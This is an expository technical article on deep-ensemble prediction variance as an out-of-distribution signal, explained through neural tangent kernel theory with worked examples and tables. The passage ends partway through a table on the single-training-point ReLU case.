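# Why the prediction variance of deep ensembles can flag unfamiliar inputs: initialisation noise and the neural tangent kernel

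## Ensemble disagreement as a signal of unfamiliar inputs

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that share the same architecture and training data but start training from different random weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Gradient descent changes these weights step by step until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Two networks with different starting weights nearly always end up computing different functions, even when both fit the examples equally well.

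Practitioners average the outputs of an ensemble to get a prediction, which is usually better than a single member's. They also use the spread of the outputs as a warning that the input may be unlike the training data. A single network often gives no such warning. For example, a classifier trained on handwritten digits returns a digit even for a photograph of a dog, sometimes with high confidence.

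### The variance score

Write $f_1, \dots, f_M$ for the trained networks. Their mean and variance at an input $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2 .$$

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies these formulas to ten networks that approximate a simulator of car-bumper crashes and reports their mean prediction plus or minus two standard deviations.

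Suppose five networks have learned to output 1 for one kind of object and −1 for another. At a familiar input of the first kind, they return 0.98, 1.01, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.02. The mean is 1.00 and the variance is 0.0002. At an unfamiliar input, they return 0.2, 1.4, −0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.412, about two thousand times larger. The fourth network alone would not have flagged this input, because its output of 0.9 looks like a fairly confident prediction of the first kind.

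Five networks are a small sample, though. If their outputs follow a bell curve, the estimated variance is typically off by around 70 percent. We can still tell a variance of 0.0002 from one of 0.4, but comparing 0.02 with 0.03 is nearly worthless.

A classifier returns one probability per class, so *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) computes the variance of each class's probability across five copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, and uses the sum of these variances as the score.

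Flagging inputs this way is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD input comes from a different source than the training data. A detector gives every input a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If three OOD inputs score 0.41, 0.09 and 0.02, and three familiar ones score 0.03, 0.01 and 0.0002, the OOD input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

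AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every variance by ten leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC is no evidence that the variances have the right size.

### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

Researchers classify ensemble variance as "epistemic uncertainty". The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) defines this as ignorance about the right model, which more data could in principle reduce. Its counterpart, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the process that generates the data, so more examples cannot remove it. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025), the remedy for high aleatoric uncertainty is to take more informative measurements of each case, while the remedy for high epistemic uncertainty is to collect more cases of that kind.

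When every member outputs both a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and its own estimate $\sigma_m^2(x)$ of the noise, the total variance splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The second term is the ensemble score from above. A noisy but very familiar input should have a large first term and a second term near zero, so the second is the natural choice for OOD detection. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can be counted in either term depending on the model class and the features.

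The second term also omits how the prediction would change with a different sample of training data, because all members train on the same data. To measure the size of this missing effect, Jain and Bates trained groups of networks on randomly reweighted copies of a dataset, with many random seeds per copy, and separated the disagreement due to the data from the disagreement due to the seeds. The seeds accounted for the larger part. This is decent support for ensembles as a practical tool, although it remains disputed whether their variance should be interpreted as uncertainty at all.

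### From heuristic to standard baseline

Committees of networks date back at least to 1990, when Hansen and Salamon used them to improve accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the modern method. At the time, most work on uncertainty in neural networks was Bayesian. It put a probability distribution over the weights and tried to update it on the data, which takes a lot of computation and requires heavy approximation. The DeepMind researchers instead proposed training about five ordinary networks, each from different random weights and with the data in a different random order.

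They also tried giving each member its own resample of the data, the classic way to diversify an ensemble of decision trees. Performance fell, because each resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples and deep networks do better with all of them. Random starting weights alone supplied enough diversity, and later work also found that they are its main source. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that changing the data order in addition to the starting weights raised disagreement by only about 4 percent on average.

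The variance of predictions across networks trained on squared error was already a common heuristic in 2016, but Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors argued against it. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points along a cubic curve, it gave worse error bands than an ensemble whose members also learned to output the noise level. For their out-of-distribution tests, they used a different score, the entropy of the averaged class probabilities, which is high when the probability spreads over many classes. With networks trained on handwritten digits, this entropy was higher on images of letters, and it rose further as the ensemble grew.

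Among the letters in that test, the members agreed most on "I", which looks like the digit 1. An input from a different source can still resemble the training data, in which case the members disagree too little to flag it.

### Where ensembles stand in 2026

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" and give them the top rating for both OOD detection and calibration. The rating is a little circular because their scale uses deep ensembles as its upper reference point. The benchmarks behind it also date from 2019 and 2020. They give the same top rating for OOD detection to a family of single-network methods that measure how densely the training data fill the network's internal feature space. These methods need one training run, while an ensemble needs $M$.

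Newer evidence mostly supports the high standing of deep ensembles on OOD detection specifically. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a 50-layer image network and three runs per method. Deep ensembles beat a single network by a wide margin on clearly foreign images, which came from a set of textures and a set of nature photographs. The single network was highly competitive, however, when the task was to abstain on inputs the model would get wrong.

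The survey adds that the ensembles' advantage narrows once their members are calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right. The finding goes back to *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020). An average of several probability forecasts is never more confident than its members are on average. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so averaging often improves their calibration. If the members are already calibrated, averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident.

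For two classes Rahaman and Thiery derive the size of the effect. Their measure of overconfidence, which is zero for a calibrated forecast, drops under averaging by

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i(x)-p_j(x))^2\big],$$

where $p_i(x)$ is member $i$'s probability for the first class. This is exactly twice the average ensemble variance of those probabilities. So the same disagreement that serves as an OOD score also sets how far averaging lowers the confidence. Their remedy is to average first and then correct the confidence of the pooled forecast with a single fitted parameter, which could halve the calibration error when training data were scarce. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, reach compatible advice from experiments on images, graphs, tables and text: tune the ensemble as a whole, because settings that suit one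 member need not suit the average.

None of this changes the ranking of inputs by variance. It weakens the case for trusting ensembles' probabilities but has little effect on the case for using ensembles as OOD detectors.

The benefit varies with the domain. On graph-structured data, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of five raised the probability assigned to the correct test labels by less than 1 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent on classic vision benchmarks, and the gain was no larger when the inputs shifted. BatchEnsemble needs fewer resources than a full ensemble because its members share most of their weights, but *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that it performed close to a single network in calibration and OOD detection.

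For language models, Ravanbakhsh and his co-authors report that disagreement falls slowly as models grow, in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. Making the models ten times larger therefore leaves between 63 and 83 percent of the disagreement. Disagreement was higher on specialised text such as chess games, chemical notation and formal proofs than on ordinary web pages, as an OOD score should be. But it does not reveal errors that all members share, and at these sizes shared errors are a real part of the total.

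### What training fixes and what it leaves open

*Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that ensemble members predict consistently on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The consistency on familiar inputs is easy to justify. Training on squared error until the error vanishes brings every member to the same target value at each training input, so the variance there is zero, and it stays small close by because the functions are continuous. Away from the data, training doesn't directly constrain the predictions, and each network keeps some trace of its random initialisation.

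Training ensemble members to agree on the data does not guarantee that they disagree elsewhere. Suppose an ensemble consists of straight lines $f(x) = a + bx$, where each member draws its starting $a$ and $b$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the only training example is at $x=1$, gradient descent fits each line to it with the smallest possible change in $(a, b)$. The variance of the predictions is then $(x-1)^2/2$, so disagreement grows with distance from the example. But if there is a second example at a different $x$, only one line passes through both points. All members then coincide, and the variance is zero everywhere, even far from the data.

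Neural networks are far more flexible than lines, but flexibility alone does not determine how fast their disagreement grows between and beyond the training points, or whether it grows in every direction. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the problem that the method works empirically but lacks an account of the built-in tendencies that make it work.

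### Kernels and Gaussian processes

The theory of wide networks draws on Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If the average is zero everywhere, the kernel $k(x,x')$, which is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$, completely determines the process. When the kernel value is large and positive, the two outputs tend to be high together and low together. The random lines above, before training, are a Gaussian process with kernel $k(x,x') = 1 + xx'$.

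Suppose an observer learns, without noise, that the function takes the values $Y$ at the inputs $X$. Among all the random functions, only those that pass through these points remain possible. Their distribution, the posterior, is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$m(x) = k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

Here $k(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $k(X,X)$ is the square matrix of kernel values among the training inputs. The variance $v(x)$ is $k(x,x)$, the variance before any data, minus the amount by which the observations reduce it. The inverse of $k(X,X)$ corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical training inputs count for little more than one. The targets $Y$ do not appear in $v(x)$, so relabelling every example changes the predictions but not the variance.

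For the lines with one example at $x=1$, the formula gives $1 + x^2 - (1+x)^2/2 = (x-1)^2/2$, the variance of the trained ensemble. Which inputs count as unfamiliar depends on the kernel, even with a single training example. With the common kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the variance is $1 - e^{-(x-1)^2}$. It reaches 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2, then levels off below 1, so distant and very distant inputs get almost the same score. With the dot product $k(x,x') = x\cdot x'$ on vectors, the variance is zero at every multiple of the training input, even one a thousand times larger.

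An untrained neural network computes a random function because its weights are random. As its hidden layers widen, this function approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, follows from the architecture. The variance of the trained ensemble is generally not $v(x)$ with this kernel, because a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, governs how gradient descent changes the outputs. The two kernels coincide only in special cases such as the random lines.

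## How training a wide network becomes a linear problem

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, while an ensemble's predictive variance is computed from its networks' outputs. To connect the two, we need to know how a change in the weights affects the output at an arbitrary input $x$. Following this effect over a whole training run is intractable for an ordinary network, but for a very wide one it yields a formula for the trained network.

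### From weight updates to output updates

Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights and $f(x,\theta)$ the output, a single number for now. With training inputs $X = (x_1,\dots,x_N)$ and labels $Y = (y_1,\dots,y_N)$, the squared error is

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i \big(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i,\theta).$$

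The gradient $\nabla f(x,\theta)$ lists how fast the output at $x$ changes with each weight. A small change in the weights therefore moves the output at $x$ by about $\nabla f(x,\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$. Inserting the step gives

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x,\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x',\theta).$$

The inner product $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Each training example moves the output at $x$ in proportion to its remaining error, and the kernel value sets how strongly and in which direction. The value is large when the outputs at $x$ and at the training example depend on the same weights in the same way.

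For a straight line $f(x) = a + bx$, the gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(1, x)$, so $\Theta(x,x') = 1 + xx'$. Suppose the line starts at $f(x) = 0$ and the only training example is $x=1$ with label 1. One step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the output by $0.1(1+x)$. The output rises by 0.2 at the training example and by 0.4 at $x=3$, and doesn't change at $x=-1$.

As the steps become very small, training turns into a continuous process called gradient flow. With the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, the outputs obey

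$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\,\Theta_t(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big).$$

This equation is exact for any smooth model, but for a neural network it is usually impossible to solve. The gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel differs from one random initialisation to the next and drifts as training changes the weights. Jacot et al. showed that both complications disappear in the limit of infinite width.

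### The NTK parameterisation

The limit only makes sense if the sizes of the outputs and gradients stay under control as the network widens. In the NTK parameterisation, layer $l+1$ of a fully connected network computes

$$x^{l+1} = \phi(z^{l+1}), \qquad z^{l+1} = b^{l+1} + \sigma_w\,W^{l+1}x^{l}\big/\sqrt{h_l}\,.$$

Here $x^0$ is the input, $h_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$. The last layer omits $\phi$. Every entry of the weight matrices $W$ and the bias vectors $b$ starts as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Kobayashi and colleagues use this form with $\sigma_w=\sqrt2$.

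Ordinary code leaves out the factor $\sigma_w/\sqrt{h_l}$ and instead draws smaller weights, with variance $\sigma_w^2/h_l$. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) point out in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the untrained functions have the same distribution either way, but the gradients scale differently. In the ordinary version, the kernel grows in proportion to the width, so the learning rate must be inversely proportional to the width to keep training stable.

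The theory also applies to the ordinary version of the network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the two versions train identically with suitable learning rates for each layer, and their convergence proof covers the ordinary version directly.

### Why every seed gives the same kernel

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of width $h$ and $d$-dimensional inputs:

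$$f(x) = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} v_i\,\phi(z_i) + c, \qquad z_i = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt d}\,w_i\cdot x + b_i .$$

Differentiating with respect to every weight and bias, and writing $z_i'$ for the value of $z_i$ at the input $x'$, gives

$$\Theta(x,x') = \underbrace{1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{h}\sum_i \phi(z_i)\phi(z_i')}_{\text{last layer}} + \underbrace{\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\,x\cdot x'\Big)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{h}\sum_i v_i^2\,\phi'(z_i)\phi'(z_i')}_{\text{first layer}} .$$

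Both sums are averages over the hidden units, up to constant factors. The units' weights are independent draws from the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers each average approaches its expected value as $h$ grows. In the limit, the kernel is therefore the same for every seed, even though the individual weights are still random.

For ReLU units without biases, with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and inputs on the unit circle in the plane, the kernel value $\Theta(x,x)$ has mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{12/h}$ at width $h$. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many units. It is 0.35 at width 100, or 17 percent of the mean, and 0.035 at width 10,000.

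For deeper networks, Jacot and his co-authors repeat the argument layer by layer, letting the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. They note that Greg Yang later proved convergence for many other architectures, with all the layers widening together. As a numerical check, they computed the kernels of four-layer networks for ten seeds at widths 500 and 10,000. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but the kernels varied visibly less between seeds in the wider networks.

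### Why the kernel stays put during training

The second fact is more surprising, because training has to change the function a lot while hardly changing its gradients. The derivative of the output with respect to each output weight $v_i$ is $\sigma_w\phi(z_i)/\sqrt h$, so each $v_i$ moves by order $1/\sqrt h$ during training. The output multiplies this change by another factor of $1/\sqrt h$, so each unit contributes a change of order $1/h$. But all $h$ weights move to reduce the same errors, so their contributions add up to a change of order 1.

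The kernel is an average over units, so these changes do not accumulate in the same way. If each term changes by about $1/\sqrt h$, the average cannot change by more than that. For a network of width 10,000, the weights move by around one percent of their typical initial size. Lee and his co-authors prove that the kernel's drift stays within order $1/\sqrt h$ throughout training, however long it runs.

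In this limit, a network with several outputs can be studied one output at a time. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outputs of an infinitely wide network stay statistically independent throughout training on squared error, even though they share all their hidden layers.

### The last layer's share and the NNGP kernel

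The NNGP kernel describes the random function that the network computes before training:

$$K(x,x') = \lim_{h\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,\theta_0)\,f(x',\theta_0)\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random initial weights. The central limit theorem makes this function Gaussian with mean zero at infinite width, because each output is a sum of many independent terms, one per hidden unit.

For the network with one hidden layer, hold the hidden units fixed and average over the random output weights $v_i$ and the bias $c$. All of them are independent with variance 1, so the cross terms vanish and the covariance of the two outputs is

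$$1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{h}\sum_i\phi(z_i)\phi(z_i').$$

This is exactly the last-layer part of the NTK above, because the output is linear in the last layer's weights. The gradient with respect to each of these weights is its coefficient $g_i(x)$, so the inner product of the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ is $\sum_i g_i(x)g_i(x')$. For independent weights of variance 1, the covariance of the outputs is the same sum. The two kernels coincide for random straight lines for the same reason, since the output there is linear in every weight.

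In a deeper network the last layer still contributes $K$, and the earlier layers add the rest. Both kernels follow from a recursion. It starts from $K^{(1)} = \Theta^{(1)} = 1 + \sigma_w^2\,x\cdot x'/d$ and adds one layer at a time:

$$K^{(l+1)} = 1 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(u')],$$

$$\Theta^{(l+1)} = K^{(l+1)} + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(u')]\;\Theta^{(l)} .$$

The expectations are over a pair $(u,u')$ of jointly Gaussian variables with covariance $K^{(l)}$. For ReLU networks they have exact formulas in terms of the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. On the unit circle, with one hidden layer and no biases as before, the values are:

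| Angle between inputs | Last layer ($K$) | First layer | NTK ($\Theta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 120° | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.06 |

The NTK is twice the NNGP kernel when the angle between two inputs is 0° and equal to it at 90°, so the two kernels are not proportional. At 120° the NNGP kernel is positive and the NTK is negative. The untrained outputs at two such inputs are therefore weakly positively correlated, but training that raises the output at one slightly lowers it at the other.

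The difference between the two kernels grows with depth. In this bias-free ReLU network, every layer adds the same amount to $\Theta(x,x)$, so with ten layers of weights the last one contributes only a tenth of it. Lee and colleagues mention one exception, which is that the two kernels are proportional at any depth if $\phi$ is the identity and there are no biases.

### The trained network in closed form

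With a constant kernel, the equation for the outputs becomes linear. The same equation results from replacing the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights,

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

and training that instead. This is linearised training. The expansion is linear in the weights but generally not in $x$, so the resulting functions can still be quite complicated.

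To solve it, begin with the errors on the training set, $r_t = f_t(X)-Y$. They satisfy $dr_t/dt = -\Theta(X,X)\,r_t$, which gives $r_t = e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\,r_0$. Putting this into the equation for an arbitrary input and integrating over time yields

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

At the end of training the exponential has vanished, and

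$$f(x) = f_0(x) + Q(x)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big), \qquad Q(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

The row $Q(x)$ holds one coefficient per training example. Sorting the terms gives a more useful reading:

$$f(x) = \underbrace{Q(x)\,Y}_{\text{interpolated labels}} + \underbrace{f_0(x)-Q(x)\,f_0(X)}_{\text{what remains of the initial function}} .$$

The first part extends the labels from the training inputs to $x$. The second part is the random initial function minus a reconstruction of it based on its values at the training inputs. At a training input the reconstruction is exact, so the second part is zero and the output equals the label. Where the kernel values $\Theta(x,X)$ are all zero, $Q(x)$ is also zero and the output is still $f_0(x)$. In between, training removes only as much of the initial function as the kernel can reconstruct from the training inputs.

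Two networks have the circle kernel from the table and a single training example, at angle 0° with label 1. In this case $Q(x) = \Theta(x,x_1)/2$.

| Angle of input | $Q(x)$ | Network A, before → after | Network B, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.40 → 1.00 | −1.00 → 1.00 | 1.40 → 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.47 | 0.60 → 0.88 | −0.50 → 0.44 | 1.10 → 0.44 |
| 120° | −0.03 | −0.70 → −0.72 | 0.30 → 0.24 | 1.00 → 0.96 |

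The networks agree at the training example, disagree less than before at 60°, and have hardly changed at 120°.

Parts of the initial function fade at different rates. Each eigenvector of $\Theta(X,X)$ is a pattern of errors across the training set, and the error along it shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot et al. found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, with the error averaged over examples. The error along the first pattern, which is nearly a constant shift of all outputs, therefore halves in about 15 units of time, while the error along the second takes about 640. If training stops early, some of the random initial function remains even at the training inputs, mostly in the slow patterns.

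The closed form holds for linearised training at any width, provided we use each network's own kernel at initialisation, the empirical NTK. Lee and his co-authors trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2048 units on 256 photographs, and its outputs closely followed the closed form's predictions. Predictions from the network's own kernel were more accurate than those from the infinite-width kernel. At this width, differences between seeds caused more error than the kernel's drift during training.

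So the members of a real ensemble differ in their initial function $f_0$ and in the coefficients $Q(x)$ used to correct it. At infinite width, only $f_0$ differs between members. If only the last layer is trained, $\Theta$ reduces to $K$ and the trained networks are samples from the Gaussian process posterior with kernel $K$. This is not true when all layers are trained.

### When the linear account applies

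Squared error makes the equation for the outputs linear. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct class. With this loss, the linearised network still obeys a differential equation with a fixed kernel, but the equation has to be solved numerically. The raw outputs also keep growing instead of settling at a target, and Lee and his co-authors found that the real and linearised networks can drift far apart late in training if they differ early on.

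The learning rate has to be small because a discrete step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, so training diverges if $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2 for any eigenvalue. The theorem of Lee and his co-authors requires $\eta < 2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel on the training set. The theorem covers training that uses the full dataset at each step, with the dataset held fixed as the width grows. In their experiments, larger datasets needed wider networks to keep the approximation equally accurate.

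$\Theta(X,X)$ must also be invertible. With three training points, the matrix for the straight-line kernel $1+xx'$ is not invertible, because no line passes through three arbitrary points. For neural networks, Jacot and his co-authors prove that the infinite-width kernel is invertible for distinct inputs of length 1, as long as there is at least one hidden layer and $\phi$ is not a polynomial. If an invertible matrix has tiny eigenvalues, the closed form is still correct, but training may take impractically long to reach it. The proofs that the kernel stays constant also assume a smoother $\phi$ than the ReLU. This seems to be a technicality, since the experiments with ReLU networks agree with the theory.

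Large width is the usual way to keep the gradients constant, but it is neither necessary nor quite sufficient. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace the linear behaviour to the scale of the outputs. Their criterion is that

$$\kappa = \|f_0(X)-Y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|^2}$$

should be much smaller than 1, where $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, at initialisation. When $\kappa$ is small, the errors disappear before the gradients have had time to change.

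Multiplying the outputs by a large factor $\alpha$ keeps the kernel nearly constant during training in almost any model. For example, if the one-weight model $\alpha(w^2-1)$ starts at $w=1$ and is trained towards a target of 1, it ends at $w^2 = 1+1/\alpha$. Its kernel is proportional to $w^2$, so it grows by a factor of $1+1/\alpha$. The kernel doubles when $\alpha=1$ but grows by only 1 percent when $\alpha=100$.

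The same analysis explains why widening the network makes its behaviour linear. In a network with one hidden layer, behaviour becomes linear as $h$ grows if the sum over units has a prefactor of $1/\sqrt h$, but a prefactor of $1/h$ gives a different limit in which the hidden units keep changing during training. The NTK parameterisation uses the $1/\sqrt h$ prefactor, and standard initialisation is equivalent to it.

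Chizat and colleagues doubt that successful networks operate in this regime. They forced a widened VGG-11, a standard image network, into it by setting $\alpha=10^7$. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset was 61.7 percent, compared with 89.7 percent under ordinary training.

Scaling up a network's outputs also scales up its initial function, so $\|\alpha f_0(X)-Y\|$ grows as fast as $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ stops shrinking. Chizat and his co-authors avoid this by subtracting each network's initial function, so that every network starts at exactly zero. In an ensemble, this removes one of the two sources of disagreement, the differences between the random initial functions. Widening the network instead makes training linear while leaving those functions at their normal size.

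## Variance from the random initial function

At infinite width, ensemble members disagree only because each starts from a different random initial function $f_0$. The predictive variance is therefore the variance of the part of $f_0$ that cannot be reconstructed with the kernel from the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs.

### The infinite-width formula

The interpolated labels $Q(x)\,Y$ are the same for every member and add nothing to the variance. Members differ only in

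$$\gamma(x) = f_0(x) - Q(x)\,f_0(X).$$

Since $f_0$ has mean zero, so does $\gamma$, and its variance is the expected value of its square. Multiplying out and replacing each product of initial outputs with its covariance $K$ gives

$$V(x) = \underbrace{K(x,x)}_{\text{before training}} + \underbrace{Q(x)\,K(X,X)\,Q(x)^{\top}}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{2\,Q(x)\,K(X,x)}_{\text{overlap}} .$$

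The second term is the variance of the reconstruction $Q(x)f_0(X)$. The third is twice its covariance with $f_0(x)$, so it is large when the reconstruction follows the initial function closely. If the reconstruction is perfect, the three terms cancel.

Lee and colleagues derived this formula and a version for unfinished training, in which $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)t})$ replaces $Q(x)$. With a single training example $x_1$ and $\Theta(x_1,x_1)=2$, the variance at that example shrinks as $e^{-4t}$.

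The trained output is a fixed linear function of the initial outputs plus a constant. Because the initial outputs are Gaussian, the trained outputs are Gaussian too, as *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) points out. The mean and variance therefore fully describe the distribution of the ensemble's predictions, about 95 percent of which lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

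To test the formula, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8192 units on 128 examples. They tracked the outputs along the line between two training examples from different classes. The mean and variance of these outputs followed the formula closely throughout training, and differed noticeably from the values for networks in which only the last layer is trained. This supports the formula for inputs between training examples, but Lee and colleagues did not test inputs far from the training examples in this experiment.

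### Training inputs, unconnected inputs and labels

At the training input $x_i$, the row $Q(x_i)$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The formula becomes $K(x_i,x_i)+K(x_i,x_i)-2K(x_i,x_i)=0$, so the members agree exactly.

If $\Theta(x,x_i)=0$ for every training input $x_i$, then $Q(x)=0$ and $V(x)=K(x,x)$, the variance before training. This condition involves only $\Theta$. The initial outputs at $x$ and $x_i$ may well be correlated, but gradient descent doesn't use that correlation.

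The variance depends on where the training inputs are but not on their labels $Y$, as in a Gaussian process posterior. It therefore does not reflect how complicated the target function is between those inputs.

Independence from the labels is a property of squared error. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, extend the theory to cross-entropy, where the raw outputs (logits) would otherwise grow without limit. One remedy is to add a penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ that pulls the weights back towards their initial values. The trained outputs $z$ on the training set then solve

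$$\Theta(X,X)\,\nabla C(z) + \beta z = \beta f_0(X),$$

where $C$ is the loss as a function of the outputs. For squared error, $\nabla C(z) = z-Y$, so the equation is linear and the labels shift every member's solution by the same amount. The variance is still independent of the labels, although it is no longer zero on the training inputs. For cross-entropy, $\nabla C$ is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which is nonlinear in $z$. How much of $f_0$ survives then depends on the labels as well.

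The other remedy is label smoothing, which gives every class a small positive target probability. Without a penalty, all members then reach the same logits on the training set, apart from a constant added to all classes. The variance formula therefore holds for the logits after removing that constant. But labels still matter if the score uses probabilities, because the same spread in the logits gives a much smaller spread in the probabilities where the ensemble is confident. For two classes, a logit difference between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to probabilities from 0.38 to 0.62, while one between 4.5 and 5.5 corresponds to 0.989 to 0.996. Plenk and colleagues also found that samples from the theoretical distribution closely matched an ensemble of networks trained from different seeds.

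### One training point and a ReLU network

The simplest neural network example has one hidden layer and no biases:

$$f(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{h}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\,\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

where all weights start as independent standard normal draws. There is one training point $x_1$ of norm (length) 1, and the test input $x$ has norm $r$ and lies at angle $\theta$ from it. The number of input dimensions doesn't matter. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give both kernels for this network. With $\theta$ in radians, they are

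$$K(x,x_1) = r\,k(\theta), \qquad k(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi},$$

$$\Theta(x,x_1) = r\,\frac{\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Also, $K(x,x)=r^2$, $K(x_1,x_1)=1$ and $\Theta(x_1,x_1)=2$. The single coefficient is therefore $Q(x) = r\,q(\theta)$, where $q(\theta)$ is half of the fraction in the second formula. Inserting everything gives

$$V(x) = r^2\,\big(1 + q^2 - 2qk\big).$$

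At 60°, for example, $k = 0.609$ and $q = 0.471$. The variance is $r^2(1+0.222-0.574) = 0.648\,r^2$, so training removes about a third of the initial variance.

| Angle | $q$ | Variance $/\,r^2$ | Standard deviation $/\,r$ | Distance to training ray $/\,r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.230 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
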